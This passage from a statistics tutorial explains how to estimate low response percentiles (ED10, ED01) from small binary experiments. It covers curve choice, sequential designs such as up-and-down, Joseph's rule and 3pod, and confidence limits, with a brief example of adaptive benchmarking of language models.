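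Model averaging fits several formulas and weights each one's estimate by how well its curve fits the data. Toxicologists often use it to calculate a benchmark dose, a reference point for setting safe exposures. It prevents an analyst from picking whichever curve gives the most convenient answer, and the spread between the estimates gives some idea of how much the result depends on the formula. But the weights come from the same data, which could not distinguish between the curves. In the 20-trial example, all three curves fit equally well, so each gets a weight of one third. Averaged on the log scale, the ED01 is about 33 units, which is a sensible compromise. The averaged one-in-a-million level is about 4 units, but it would nearly double without the Weibull curve, so the average at that level mostly reflects which formulas the analyst chose to include.

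### Fits without a formula

An isotonic fit assumes only that the chance of a response never falls as the level rises. Suppose groups of 10 devices at 40, 60, 80, 120 and 180 units give 1, 0, 3, 6 and 9 responses. The drop from one response to none violates the assumption, so the method pools those two groups and assigns both the combined rate of 1 in 20, or 5%. The other groups keep their observed rates of 30%, 60% and 90%. Interpolating on a log scale between 60 units (5%) and 80 units (30%) gives an ED10 of about 64 units.

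The same isotonic fit gives no estimate of the ED01. Below 40 units, any curve that stays between 0% and 5% and never falls as the level rises is equally acceptable, so the ED01 might be 39 units or 1 unit. This avoids a false answer, but an engineer who needs the ED01 still has to collect more data or assume something about the curve.

*Binary Outcome Models with Extreme Covariates* (Liu and Wang, 2024) describes the same trade-off in economic data. Logit and probit models can be badly biased in the tail, while methods that assume no formula are very imprecise there because there are so few observations. Liu and Wang instead assume a simple power law in the tail and leave the middle of the curve unspecified, so the middle does not determine the shape of the tail. In their simulations, this method outperformed both alternatives. But it estimates the tail only from observations in the tail,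 and a small experiment has very few of them.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

Broniatowski and Miranda (2021), in *A sequential design for extreme quantiles estimation under binary sampling*, try to make rare failures common enough to observe. Their problem comes from aircraft engines, whose designers want the stress at which only one specimen in 1,000 fails from fatigue. The method, known as splitting, comes from computer simulation of rare events. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. If R is a specimen's strength and s₁ > s₂ > … > s_m are falling stress levels, then

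P(R ≤ s_m) = P(R ≤ s₁) × P(R ≤ s₂ | R ≤ s₁) × … × P(R ≤ s_m | R ≤ s_(m−1)).

Each factor after the first is the chance that a specimen weak enough to fail at one level would also fail at the next level down. With factors of 20% to 30%, a few dozen trials per step produce plenty of failures. Five factors of 25% multiply to a probability of about 0.1%.

Weak specimens are hard to find because a test that reveals a specimen's weakness also destroys it. Broniatowski and Miranda propose to manufacture them by building spherical flaws into the metal, with larger flaws at each step. Tests on a preliminary batch of 27 specimens, with flaws of up to 1.8 millimetres, measured how average strength falls as flaw size grows. The method then assumes that flawed specimens have the same distribution of strengths as the naturally weakest sound ones. This replaces an assumption about the shape of a curve with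 one about materials, which engineers may be better able to judge. However, the tests measured only average strength, and the method needs the whole distribution to match.

Broniatowski and Miranda's method still needs a formula to choose each new stress level. In simulations with about 50 trials per step and 250 in all, the average error in the one-in-1,000 point was between 22% and 50%, and the standard deviation of the errors was 45% to 72% of the true value, measured on the reciprocal of strength. Ordinary maximum likelihood did worse, so they required the fit at each step to agree with the failure rate at the previous step. They acknowledge that standard tests cannot check the formula, because nobody observes the strengths themselves, and they rely on expert judgement instead.

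For comparison, they simulated the staircase method, which lowers the stress after a failure and raises it after a survival. With 100 trials and normally distributed strengths, the staircase missed the one-in-1,000 point by about 180% on average, because its estimated spread was two and a half times too large. This probably overstates the staircase's error. In 25 staircase trials on detonators, Teller and colleagues got a standard error for the spread of about 40%, which suggests about 20% for 100 trials.

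### A test for heavy tails

Ji and colleagues' diagnostic checks whether the curve's tail is thin or heavy, which is a narrower question than which formula is right. Probit and logit curves are both thin-tailed, meaning that far from the midpoint the chance of the rarer outcome falls faster than any power of x. In a heavy tail it falls only as a power of x, so surprising results stay much more common at extreme levels. The test takes the k highest stimulus levels among units that did not respond and compares the gaps between them with the gaps a thin tail would produce. A mirror-image version uses responses at very low levels.

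To have an 80% chance of detecting a heavy tail at the 5% significance level, the test needs about 56 surprising results at the extremes when the tail is very heavy and about 100 when it is somewhat lighter. In simulated samples of 1,000 with 50 such results at each end, the test detected the heavier of two tails 51% of the time and the lighter one 17%. An experiment with a few dozen trials might contain two or three such results.

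The stimulus levels must also have a heavy tail, measured on the original scale rather than as logarithms. This can happen in survey data but not when an experimenter picks a handful of levels. Ji and colleagues applied the test to Chinese firms, with firm size as the stimulus and filing a patent as the response, and rejected a thin tail. Even a clear rejection has two possible explanations, because a logit curve in the logarithm of the level also has a power-law tail on the original scale, although a probit curve in the logarithm does not.

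### Inside and outside the tested range

The choice of formula matters less when the experimenter interpolates, estimating a percentile between levels with informative results, because every reasonable curve has to pass close to the observed response rates there. It matters more when the experimenter extrapolates beyond those levels, where only the formula constrains the curve. The three curves fitted to the same 20 results give exactly the same ED10, because one of the two test levels had a 10% response rate. Their estimates differ by about 10% for the ED05, by a factor of 1.5 for the ED01 and by a factor of 12 for the one-in-a-million level.

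With 20 trials, chance still causes more error in the ED01 than the choice of curve does. In the previous section, 95% of estimates fell between 16 and 71 units even though the formula was correct. About 300 trials would be needed to shrink that range to the size of the disagreement between the curves. Beyond that point, an experimenter gains more by testing at lower levels than by repeating the same ones.

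Estimating the tail can still require extrapolation even when the plan includes a very low level. If 10 devices at 20 units all fail to respond, the true response rate there could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. With 30 trials at the ED10, an experimenter can expect about three responses, enough for a rough estimate of the curve there.

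## Where to place the trials

An experimenter can choose which levels to test, and a good choice can improve the estimate as much as dozens of extra trials would. The best levels depend on the unknown midpoint and spread, so many designs are sequential. Some of these designs target the midpoint, some target the low percentile directly, and others use a fitted curve to calculate the most informative next level.

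### The best levels for one percentile

Neyer gives the best placement of trials for a probit curve, assuming the planner knows the true curve. To estimate any percentile between about 5.8% and 94.2%, every trial should be at that percentile. For a more extreme percentile, the trials should be split between two levels, 1.575 spreads below and above the midpoint, with most of them on the same side as the target percentile.

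To see why, imagine an experimenter who already knows the midpoint. Only the spread is left to estimate, and the error in x_p = μ + z_p σ is simply z_p times the error in σ. Trials 1.575 spreads from the midpoint, on either side, are the most informative about σ, at 0.608/σ² each. The variance of the estimated percentile after n trials is therefore at least

z_p²σ² / (0.608n).

An experimenter who doesn't know the midpoint can't beat this figure, but can equal it. The trick is to put a share

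½(1 + 1.575/|z_p|)

of the trials at the level on the target's side. Errors in the midpoint and the spread then partly cancel, by just enough to remove the cost of not knowing the midpoint. If the target is less than 1.575 spreads from the midpoint, this share comes out above 100%, so no experiment can reach the bound, and testing at the target is best.

For the ED01, the share is 84%. The best 20-trial plan for the example device puts 17 trials at 48 units and 3 at 207 units. The table compares the large-sample standard errors of three 20-trial plans.

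| Percentile | Even split at ±1.138 spreads | All trials at the target | Best plan | Share of the best plan on the target's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED10 | 0.54σ | 0.38σ | 0.38σ | all, at the target |
| ED05 | 0.63σ | 0.47σ | 0.47σ | 98% |
| ED01 | 0.81σ | 0.83σ | 0.67σ | 84% |
| 0.1% level | 1.03σ | 2.10σ | 0.89σ | 75% |

The even split would need about 30 trials to estimate the ED01 as well as the best plan does with 20, and about 40 to do the same for the ED10. Testing at the target is as good as any other plan for targets down to the ED05, but for the 0.1% level it is worse than the even split by a factor of two. The test levels also depend on the formula for the curve. With a logit curve, the 5.8% and 94.2% points become the 8.3% and 91.7% points by the same argument.

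The best plan for the ED01 is unsuitable as it stands, because about 90% of such experiments would give no estimate of the spread. An estimate requires overlapping results, which means both at least one response in the 17 trials at 48 units (a 64% chance) and at least one non-response in the 3 trials at 207 units (a 16% chance). The plan is more useful as a target for a sequential design once that design has found overlap.

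### Up-and-down rules

In the oldest and simplest sequential design, the experimenter lowers the stimulus one step after a response and raises it one step after a non-response. According to *Up-and-Down* (Oron and Flournoy, 2024), researchers in sensory studies and explosives testing invented this up-and-down method independently in the 1940s. Explosives engineers call it the Bruceton method. It became popular partly because people could analyse the results by hand.

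The trials settle around a balance point, the level where a move up and a move down are equally likely. Under the Bruceton rule, the chance of moving down is the response probability P and the chance of moving up is 1 − P, so the balance point is the midpoint, where P = 0.5.

The Bruceton method is a poor design for estimating the tail because it concentrates trials near the midpoint. If the step size equals the spread σ and one of the levels is the midpoint, about 42% of the trials are at the midpoint and another 50% are split between the levels one step above and below it. The standard error of the ED01 after 20 trials is then about 1.07σ, and the method needs roughly two and a half times as many trials as the best plan for the same precision.

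Changing the rule for going up moves the balance point. Oron and Flournoy describe two common versions for low percentiles, and in both a response still means going down a step:

- **Biased coin.** After a non-response, the experimenter goes up with probability p/(1 − p) and otherwise repeats the same level. The chances of going up and down are equal when P = p, so the rule can target any percentile below the midpoint. For the ED10, the chance of going up is one in nine.
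- **k-in-a-row.** The experimenter goes up only after k non-responses in a row at the same level. The balance point is where such a run has a 50% chance, which means P = 1 − 0.5^(1/k). This gives 29% for k = 2, 21% for k = 3, 16% for k = 4 and 11% for k = 6.

A third version tests subjects in small groups, for example going up if neither of two subjects responds and down if either does. The "3+3" design used in early-phase cancer studies looks similar but isn't an up-and-down design. It gives no dose to more than six patients and never goes back up after stepping down, so the trials can't settle around a target.

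These rules become very slow far into the tail. Targeting the ED05 requires k = 13 or 14, so 50 trials allow at most three steps up. For the ED01, k is 69, and a few dozen trials would not be enough for a single step up.

The starting level therefore matters a lot. Oron, Souter and Flournoy (2022), in *Supplement to Up-and-Down “Understanding Research Methods” Article*, simulated experiments with 50 trials aimed at the ED90, the mirror image of the ED10. The rule went down only after six responses in a row, so starting from the highest dose wasted many trials, and 10% of the experiments gave no estimate. Using the plain up-and-down rule until the first non-response cut the typical error by about 20% and the share of experiments without an estimate to about 1%, but it slightly increased the error when the experiment started at the target or only somewhat above it. For a low percentile the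 directions are reversed, so the slow start is from below.

### Robbins-Monro and Joseph's correction

Up-and-down steps have a fixed length. In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro proposed steps that shrink as the experiment goes on:

x_(n+1) = x_n − (c/n)(y_n − p),

where y_n is 1 for a response and 0 for a non-response. A response lowers the level by c(1 − p)/n, and a non-response raises it by cp/n. At the target these moves cancel on average. The estimate is simply the level that the next trial would have used. In theory, the best value of c is one divided by the slope of the response curve at the target.

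The rule works well for the midpoint, but in the tail one unlucky response can ruin it. Suppose the experimenter targets the ED10 of the example device, knows the slope there, and starts at exactly the right level, 55 units. The first device has a one in ten chance of responding. If it does, the rule drops the level to about 5 units, where a response is practically impossible. Every later step up is tiny, so returning to 55 units takes more than 12,000 non-responses.

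In 2004 Joseph, in *Efficient Robbins-Monro Procedure for Binary Data*, traced this failure to the assumption that the response curve is a straight line near the target, which is badly wrong in the tail. The corrected rule is

x_(n+1) = x_n − a_n(y_n − b_n).

The number b_n starts between p and one half and moves towards p, so the search first aims closer to the midpoint and then at more extreme levels later. Joseph calculates a_n and b_n in advance from a probit curve, a guess at its slope, and an assumption about how far the starting level might be from the target.

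For the example, suppose the experimenter allows a standard deviation of 0.2 for the error in the starting level. The value of b is then 0.18 in the first trial, 0.17 in the second and 0.14 by the fifth. Here are the two rules after the same unlucky start, followed by non-responses:

| Trial | Result | Level under Robbins-Monro (units) | Level under Joseph's rule (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | response | 55 | 55 |
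| 2 | none | 5.2 | 35 |
| 3 | none | 6.0 | 37 |
| 4 | none | 6.5 | 40 |
| 5 | none | 6.9 | 42 |
| 6 | none | 7.3 | 44 |

Joseph's rule returns to 55 units after 13 non-responses. Part of its advantage over the original rule comes from its smaller first drop, which reflects the experimenter's confidence in the starting level. Joseph gives a fairer example, for the 25% point of a logit curve, in which both rules make the same first drop. The original rule then takes at least 30 steps to recover, while Joseph's takes 5.

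But the correction doesn't make up for starting too low. If the first trial is at 10 units instead of 55, with the same misplaced confidence, all 20 trials will almost certainly produce non-responses and end at about 20 units. A start equally far above the target does less harm, because each response at first lowers the level four to six times as much as a non-response raises it.

Joseph tested the corrected rule in simulations with 20 trials and six different response curves, including skewed and heavy-tailed ones. The targets ranged from 10% to 90%, with 1,000 runs for each. The corrected rule had smaller errors than the original throughout, though the two were about equal near the midpoint and the gap was largest at the extremes. This is good evidence that the correction works for the ED10 even when the curve isn't a probit. The simulations provide little evidence about the ED01, which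 is below the tested range, and Joseph compared the rule only with the original, not with designs that fit a curve.

### Designs that fit a curve as they go

Neyer's D-optimal test first searches for overlap. The experimenter supplies a range for the midpoint and a guess at the spread, and runs the first trial in the middle of the range. If the early results are all the same, the search moves outwards in growing jumps until it has both a response and a non-response. It then keeps halving the gap between the highest non-response and the lowest response until the gap is no wider than the guessed spread. After that, it tests further out, and it reduces the guessed spread by a fifth each time the results still don't overlap.

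Once they do, the program fits a probit curve after every trial and chooses the next level to add the most joint information about the midpoint and the spread. The "D" stands for the determinant of the information matrix, which measures this joint information. The trials gather near two levels, 1.138 spreads above and below the midpoint. An experimenter who wants only one percentile can change the criterion at this stage so that the program approaches the best plan for that percentile.

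*Three-phase optimal design of sensitivity experiments* (Wu and Tian, 2014) combines several of these ideas in a design called 3pod. Wu sums up its three phases as search, estimate and approximate in *A new procedure for sensitivity testing with two stress factors*. The first phase looks for overlap, the second uses the D-optimal criterion, and the third runs Joseph's rule from the estimated percentile, so the rule starts at a level based on data instead of a guess.

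Wu also explains why a search can get stuck. Suppose the highest non-response for the example device is at 90 units and the lowest response is at 110. Any trial between those levels only narrows the gap, whatever the result. 3pod therefore tests outside the gap, by 0.3 of the guessed spread. If the guess is right, it tests first at 126 units, where it needs a non-response, and if that fails, at 78 units, where it needs a response. The chance that one of the two trials succeeds is about 51%. If neither does, the guessed spread is probably too large, so 3pod cuts it by a third and tries again.

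### What the simulations found

Each of these designs has supporting simulations, often run by its inventor. Oron and colleagues complain that researchers used to test designs on a few chosen curves, which tended to suit the researcher's preferred method. In the 2007 thesis *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem*, Oron had already warned that experiments often fail under any method and that statisticians express too much confidence in their favourites.

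In a 1994 study that Joseph cites, Young and Easterling compared designs that estimate the whole curve with designs that target a percentile directly. They simulated tests with 20, 35 and 50 trials to estimate the 99% and 99.9% points. When the true curve was a probit, estimating μ and σ and then calculating the percentile was more accurate than targeting it directly. But the calculated percentiles lost more accuracy when the true curve had another shape.

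Wu and Tian reported that 3pod was more efficient and robust than the existing methods, and that Neyer's test often failed to reach overlap while 3pod rarely did. Neyer replied that they had programmed a different algorithm from the one in his flow chart and software, perhaps because of an ambiguous sentence in his original paper. In his own simulations of 4,000 runs per setting, 3pod was usually slightly better at reaching overlap, but Neyer's test was much better when the guessed range was far from the true midpoint. He traced the difference to the early search, where 3pod expands its range by equal steps and his test uses increasing ones.

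Neyer then compared designs for single percentiles, copying the results for 3pod and Joseph's rule from Wu and Tian. The table gives the typical error, measured in spreads. In each cell, the first figure is for a correct initial guess at the spread and the second is for a guess four times too large.

| Design | ED10, 40 trials | ED01, 60 trials | 0.1% level, 80 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyer's search, then best levels for the percentile | 0.33 / 0.36 | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.51 / 0.53 |
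| Neyer's D-optimal test throughout | 0.43 / 0.46 | 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.59 / 0.60 |
| 3pod, with 25 trials before the last phase | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.57 / 0.51 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Refit after each trial and test at the estimated percentile | 0.36 / 0.48 | 1.18 / 1.27 | 1.81 / 2.24 |
| Joseph's rule alone | 0.27 / 0.44 | 0.41 / 4.95 | 0.60 / 8.44 |

Joseph's rule is the most accurate design for both the ED10 and the ED01 when the first guess is good. If the guess is bad, its error for the ED01 is nearly five spreads, or a factor of about ten for the example device, though the ED10 estimate suffers much less. The rule that always tests at the current estimate of the percentile does reasonably well for the ED10 but badly for lower percentiles, as the theory of optimal placement would suggest.

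Neyer's ranking isn't neutral. His company sells the software that came out best. The simulated thresholds were also normally distributed, which suits a design that calculates its answer from a probit curve, whereas the last phase of 3pod doesn't use the curve explicitly.

The US Defense Department had reason to want an outside comparison, because its armour tests rarely use as many as 20 shots and the V50 may no longer be enough for modern armour. *Ballistic Resistance Testing Techniques*, by Johnson, Freeman and colleagues, compared seven designs for estimating the V50 and the V10. The simulated tests used 20 or 40 shots, with a true V50 of 2,400 feet per second and a true spread of 75 or 150. The guessed midpoint was either right or two spreads off, and the guessed spread was always too low or too high by a factor of two or three. Each shot also missed its intended velocity by up to 10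 feet per second. The study simulated 1,000 tests for each of 336 combinations.

Joseph's rule had the smallest median error for the V10, followed by a "delayed" version of Robbins-Monro and then 3pod. The first two were the worst for the V50, because they put few shots near it. Up-and-down, Neyer's test and the Langlie method (an older design with variable steps) all biased the V10 estimate towards the V50. The k-in-a-row rule failed when the guessed spread was twice the true one, because its steps were then too large to settle at the V10. The delayed Robbins-Monro rule became erratic beyond 20 shots, when its steps became smaller than the error in the velocity.

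Joseph's rule did better in the Defense Department study than in Neyer's table, partly because the study went no lower than the V10 and never overstated the spread by more than a factor of three. Johnson and colleagues judged 3pod the most robust choice for estimating several percentiles. *Tutorial on Sensitivity Testing in Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Johnson, Freeman and Chen, 2016), a later guide for defence testers from the same institute, recommends either 3pod or Neyer's test.

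For an ED10, a tail-seeking rule is a good choice if earlier work has roughly located the percentile. It also depends less on the shape of the curve. For an ED01 with a few dozen trials, it is safer to find overlap first and then use the levels that best inform that percentile, but the estimate will be only as accurate as the formula assumed for the curve.

### Reading an ED95 from an ED50 experiment

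Anaesthetists want to know the dose that works for nearly every patient, often the ED95, which is as hard to estimate as an ED05. Many studies use the ordinary up-and-down method, which targets the ED50, and then estimate the ED95 from a fitted curve.

Oron and colleagues strongly advise against reporting any dose except the design's target, because the design itself biases the observed response rates. *Bias induced by adaptive dose-finding designs* (Flournoy and Oron, 2019) derives a formula for this bias. For example, a dose well below the midpoint might have a true response rate of 10%. If the first patient given that dose doesn't respond, the design moves to a higher dose and may never return, which leaves an observed rate of zero. If the patient does respond, the design moves to a lower dose and will probably return later, and the added results dilute the initial 100% rate. In the extreme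 case where the design always returns after a response and never after a non-response, the average observed rate is about 5%, half the true rate.

The same thing happens in reverse above the midpoint. The observed rates are nearly unbiased around the target and too extreme on either side, so the fitted curve is too steep and the estimated ED95 tends to be too low.

With enough patients, an ED95 fitted to up-and-down data will converge on the true value if the curve really is a probit, because the likelihood is the same however the experimenter chose the levels. But these studies are small, and an up-and-down experiment with steps of one spread needs about 2.8 times as many patients as the best plan for the ED95, even under the large-sample formula, which ignores the bias.

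Recent studies show how imprecise ED95 estimates from such data can be. *Median effective dose of fospropofol disodium for suppression of the cough reflex* describes 29 patients who received 6, 8, 10 or 12 mg/kg of a sedative before doctors changed their breathing tubes. The estimated ED50 was 9.41 mg/kg, with a 95% interval from 8.08 to 10.64. The estimated ED95 was 12.66 mg/kg, higher than any dose in the study, with an interval from 11.01 to 26.05. None of the six patients at 12 mg/kg coughed, but that result is consistent with a true coughing rate as high as 39%.

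In *Effective doses of propofol and oliceridine fumarate for painless hysteroscopy*, the choice of interval method mattered most. The usual approximation gave an ED95 of propofol between 1.840 and 2.605 mg/kg, while Fieller's method gave 2.015 to 8.305. The researchers mainly reported the narrower interval, partly because doctors know from other sources that 8.305 mg/kg is far above any dose they would use. But an upper limit that high is a sign that the experiment's data barely determine the slope of the curve.

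The alternative is to design the experiment for the high percentile from the start. *Determining ED90 of Flumazenil for Selective Respiratory Distress Improvement Using Remimazolam* used a biased-coin design aimed at the ED90, with 60 patients. Oron and colleagues found this kind of target manageable in simulations with 50 trials, where nominal 90% intervals for the ED90 contained the true value 85% to 90% of the time. For the ED95, coverage fell to 80% or less, and they concluded that about 100 trials or more would be necessary.

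Some statisticians prefer the continual reassessment method, which updates a model of the curve after each patient and gives the next patient the dose that seems closest to the target. In *A Monte Carlo simulation study comparing the up and down, biased-coin up*, Fils, Kapessidou and colleagues (2023) compared it with up-and-down designs for the ED90 and ED95. They noted that it is reported to be more precise in the statistical literature, and suggested that it may have ethical advantages. Oron's thesis found that in small samples, a run of unusually sensitive or resistant patients can send the method to the wrong dose, so identical experiments can give very different results.

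### When the curve moves

All these designs assume that the response curve stays the same throughout the experiment. *Failure of Optimal Design Theory?* (Cui, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes toxicologists' use of optimal design on sea urchin embryos. In summer 2022, they tested 8,163 embryos at doses chosen by a toxicologist. They fitted a curve to the results and used it to calculate better doses for a second experiment, on 2,070 embryos, in December. One aim was to estimate the RD50 more precisely, which is the dose at which half the embryos develop a particular malformation.

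The December curve fitted poorly, and the estimated RD50 was about a tenth of the summer value. Cui and colleagues suspect that the urchins' tolerance had changed between the two seasons, perhaps for genetic reasons. If so, the optimal doses no longer suited the urchins being tested. Two further experiments in 2024 used doses meant to work across the nine different curves from the nine days of summer testing.

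The results for optimal design were mixed. Cui and colleagues compared the four sets of doses under each of the four fitted curves, adjusting for sample size. The toxicologist's original doses were always the best for estimating all the parameters together, even compared with a design made for that purpose. But the two designs partly aimed at the RD50 were always better for estimating it than the original doses, which were only 53% to 77% as efficient as the best design for the RD50.

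This problem affects estimates of a low percentile more than estimates of an RD50. The best plan for an ED01 uses only two levels, and if the true curve is a couple of spreads away from where the planner assumed, most of the trials may produce no responses at all. Placing some trials across a wider range of levels protects against this error, but makes the estimate less precise when the planner's assumption is correct.

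### Adaptive tests for language models

Developers of AI tests have begun to choose items in a similar way. A fixed benchmark gives every model the same questions, so strong models pass nearly all of them and weak models nearly none, and the scores no longer distinguish strong models from each other. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) look for items that a given model passes about half the time.

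They use the Rasch model, a logit curve in which the chance of passing depends only on the difference between the model's ability θ and the item's difficulty β:

P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − β))).

Item difficulty serves as the stimulus level, and the pass rate falls as difficulty rises. Wang and colleagues first ran nine reference models 40 times on each item to estimate its difficulty. The items cover refusing harmful requests, refusing harmless ones by mistake, following detailed instructions, and standing by a correct answer under pressure. They then give a new model whichever item is most informative at its current estimated ability. If the model is stronger or weaker than all the reference models, a search program writes new items by adding complications to simple requests and keeps those with a pass rate near 50%.

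For new models within the range of the reference models, the adaptive estimate differed from the estimate based on the full set of items by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 on the logit scale. Outside that range, it could be far off. For example, Falcon-H1R-7B scored 4.91 for refusing harmful requests on the adaptive test and 3.60 on the full set. After the program added 47 usable new items, the estimate was between 3.12 and 3.28. As with the search phases of Neyer's test and 3pod, the adaptive part works well only once there are levels on both sides of the midpoint.

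The Rasch model fixes the slope of the curve in advance, so an estimate of ability is enough to calculate any percentile. For example, the difficulty at which a model passes 10% of the time is always 2.2 logits above its ability. It therefore makes sense to choose items with pass rates near 50%, which give the most information about ability. An item with a 5% pass rate gives only about a fifth as much.

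That figure comes from the formula, which trials near 50% hardly test. Wang and colleagues found signs that the formula is only approximate. When they left out one reference model at a time, the typical item's estimated difficulty shifted 2.5 to 3.6 times as much as chance alone would explain under the Rasch model. Other adaptive tests, such as Fluid Benchmarking, let the slope vary from item to item, but estimating those slopes requires results from many more models (102 for Fluid Benchmarking).

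## Confidence limits and direct bounds

Safety requirements often contain two percentages with different meanings. Fay, Hutto and colleagues (2016), in *The Three-Phase Optimal Design Test Meets Reality*, use the example of a hypothetical weapon that discharges only if a stack of insulating blankets is thick enough. The task is to find a thickness that gives a 99.99% chance of discharge, at a 95% confidence level. The 99.99% is the weapon's required reliability, which allows an average of one failure in 10,000 uses, while the 95% accounts for the experimenter's uncertainty about whether the chosen thickness achieves it.

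The weapon's nominal spread was 0.050 metres, but the fitted curve's was only 0.029 metres. The fitted curve puts the 99.99% point at about 1.86 metres. On the nominal curve, about 1% of discharges fail at that thickness, roughly 100 times as many as the requirement allows. A confidence limit is meant to protect against this kind of error.

### Percentiles and limits on the same data

Any percentile can have a lower confidence limit, including the midpoint, and people often report a 5% point without one.

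The table shows the estimates from a probit curve fitted to the 20 results used earlier to compare the curves, with 95% lower limits from three methods. One of the 10 devices tested at 59 units responded, as did nine of the 10 tested at 169.

| Percentile | True level (units) | Estimate | Delta-method limit | Likelihood-ratio limit | Fieller limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED50 | 100 | 100 | 77 | 76 | 74 |
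| ED10 | 55 | 59 | 41 | 35 | 32 |
| ED05 | 47 | 51 | 34 | 27 | 24 |
| ED01 | 34 | 39 | 23 | 16 | 14 |

The 95% lower limit of 76 units applies to the midpoint, the level at which half the devices respond. At 76 units, 28% of devices respond, though an engineer might read "95% lower limit" as meaning that only 5% do. With thousands of trials, this limit would rise almost to the midpoint itself, 100 units, whereas the lower limit for the ED05 would rise only to 47 units.

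### Limits from a fitted curve

The delta method is the simplest of the three. It puts the estimated spread into the variance formula for a percentile, takes the square root to get a standard error, and subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the estimate. This assumes that estimates are normally distributed around the true value. In small experiments the distribution is skewed, because the data rule out a very small spread much more firmly than a very large one, or the reverse, depending on the results. The skew hardly matters for the midpoint, but for the ED01 the delta-method limit is 40% higher than the likelihood-ratio limit.

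For each candidate value of the percentile, the likelihood-ratio method finds the best-fitting curve that passes through that value and compares its likelihood with that of the best curve overall. The 95% lower limit is the lowest candidate whose log-likelihood is within 1.35 of the maximum. The US Environmental Protection Agency usually prefers this method to the delta method (*Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance*, 2012) because its limits tend to have better coverage, meaning that they fall on the correct side of the true value about as often as they should.

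A probit curve is a straight line on the probit scale. Calculating a percentile from that line requires dividing by its slope, which is risky if the slope might be close to zero. Fieller's method avoids the division by checking, for each candidate level, whether the line's height there is compatible with the target percentage. It still assumes that the estimated intercept and slope are normally distributed.

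Both of these methods can give an unbounded interval. Suppose an experimenter tests 10 devices at 79 units and 10 at 126, half a spread on either side of the midpoint. The most likely result is three responses at the lower level and seven at the higher. The two-sided 95% Fieller interval for the ED05 then contains every level below 74 units and every level above about 118,000 units. An ED05 in the upper range would make sense only if stronger stimuli produced fewer responses.

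The delta method gives an interval of 21 to 112 units for the same data, but the unbounded interval is more accurate. A flat line, with a 50% chance of a response at every level, fits these 20 results almost as well as the best curve, and a 95% likelihood-ratio test doesn't reject it. Because the data can't rule out a flat curve, they can't set a lower limit on the ED05. Changing the formula won't fix this, so the experimenter needs trials further from the midpoint.

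### Coverage with 20 and 50 trials

Two groups of 10 devices can produce only 121 different results, so each method's coverage can be calculated exactly. The table gives this coverage for the 20-trial plan and for a 50-trial version with 25 devices at each level. The calculations assume that the probit curve is correct and that the experimenter has found the best levels, so real experiments will usually do worse.

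| Method | 20 trials: experiments that give a limit | 20 trials: limits below the true ED05 or ED01 | 50 trials: experiments that give a limit | 50 trials: limits below the true ED05 | 50 trials: limits below the true ED01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 55% | 100% | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Fieller | 55% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| Likelihood ratio | 100% | 84% | 100% | 95% | 93% |

The perfect scores at 20 trials are misleading because the delta and Fieller methods give no limit for the 45% of experiments without overlap. The scores therefore cover only the experiments with overlap, which have flatter fitted curves and lower limits.

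The likelihood-ratio method is the best of the three for a small experiment. It gives a lower limit even without overlap, because the results still rule out very large spreads. In 16% of the 20-trial experiments this limit is too high, about three times as often as it should be. Most of these errors are tiny. If no device responds at 59 units and nine respond at 169, the limit is about 1% above the true value. The worst case is no responses at 59 units and 10 at 169. The limit for the ED05 is then 52 units, where 7.6% of devices respond, and the limit for the ED01 is 42 units, where 2.9% do.

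### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formulas with simulation. In the version most relevant here, a program generates hundreds of artificial experiments from the fitted curve, estimates the percentile from each one, and takes the 5% point of those estimates as the lower limit. This assumes that the fitted curve resembles the true one and that the artificial experiments vary as real ones do.

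With 20 trials, neither assumption is safe. In the example above, the fitted response rates are 10% and 90%, so 58% of the artificial experiments would have no overlap. The limit then depends on how the program handles those failed fits.

In *A new bayesian framework for dose-response modelling and benchmark dose determination*, Aerts, Kremer and colleagues (2026) estimated the dose that raises the response by 10%, using counts of malformations and variations in rat fetuses with eight observations per dose. A bootstrap with 1,000 runs gave a 90% interval from 0.000021 to 0.62, so the upper end was almost 30,000 times the lower end. More runs would not solve this, because such a small dataset can produce only a limited number of distinct artificial datasets. A Bayesian analysis gave 0.176 to 1.434, a ratio of about 8.

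This comparison isn't neutral, since the paper presents the Bayesian software that did better, and the two programs use different sets of curves. Both programs' lower limits had poor coverage in one of the paper's simulations, which used continuous measurements from 80 subjects and a true curve that was extremely steep near zero dose. Only 77% of the nominal 95% Bayesian lower limits fell below the true dose, compared with 73% for the bootstrap.

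### Penalties and priors

When the results don't overlap, one remedy is to penalise extreme curves. David Firth proposed a widely used penalty in 1993, originally to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood in small samples. For a logit curve fitted to two test levels, this penalty has the same effect as adding half a response and half a non-response at each level.

In the earlier example, none of 10 devices responded at 59 units and eight of 10 responded at 169. Maximum likelihood puts every percentile at 169 units. With Firth's penalty, the fitted rates are 0.5 out of 11 and 8.5 out of 11, and the estimated ED01 is 40 units. This estimate is far more sensible, but it depends largely on the half-response that the penalty adds at 59 units. Adding quarters instead of halves would give 49 units. The penalty gives a finite estimate, but it can't supply the information about the spread that the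 data lack.

In a Bayesian analysis, the added information is an explicit prior distribution for the midpoint and spread. The analysis gives a credible interval, which differs in meaning from a confidence interval. A 95% lower credible limit is a value that the true percentile exceeds with 95% probability, given the prior, the data and the assumed curve. If the prior is wrong, limits calculated this way may fall below the true percentile in fewer than 95% of repeated experiments.

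The prior can matter as much as the data. Suppose two engineers analyse the results with one response at 59 units and nine at 169, for which maximum likelihood puts the spread at 0.178. Both are 95% sure that the true spread is within a factor of 1.8 of their own guess. One guesses 0.1 and the other 0.3, while the true value is 0.2. On a log scale, each prior carries about as much weight as the 20 trials, so the updated estimates are roughly halfway between guess and data:

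| Prior guess at the spread | Updated spread | Estimated ED01 (units) | True share responding there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 49 | 6% |
| none (maximum likelihood) | 0.18 | 39 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 29 | 0.4% |

The engineer who guessed too low also gets a narrower interval for the spread than the data alone would give, and the output doesn't show that the mistaken guess made it narrower.

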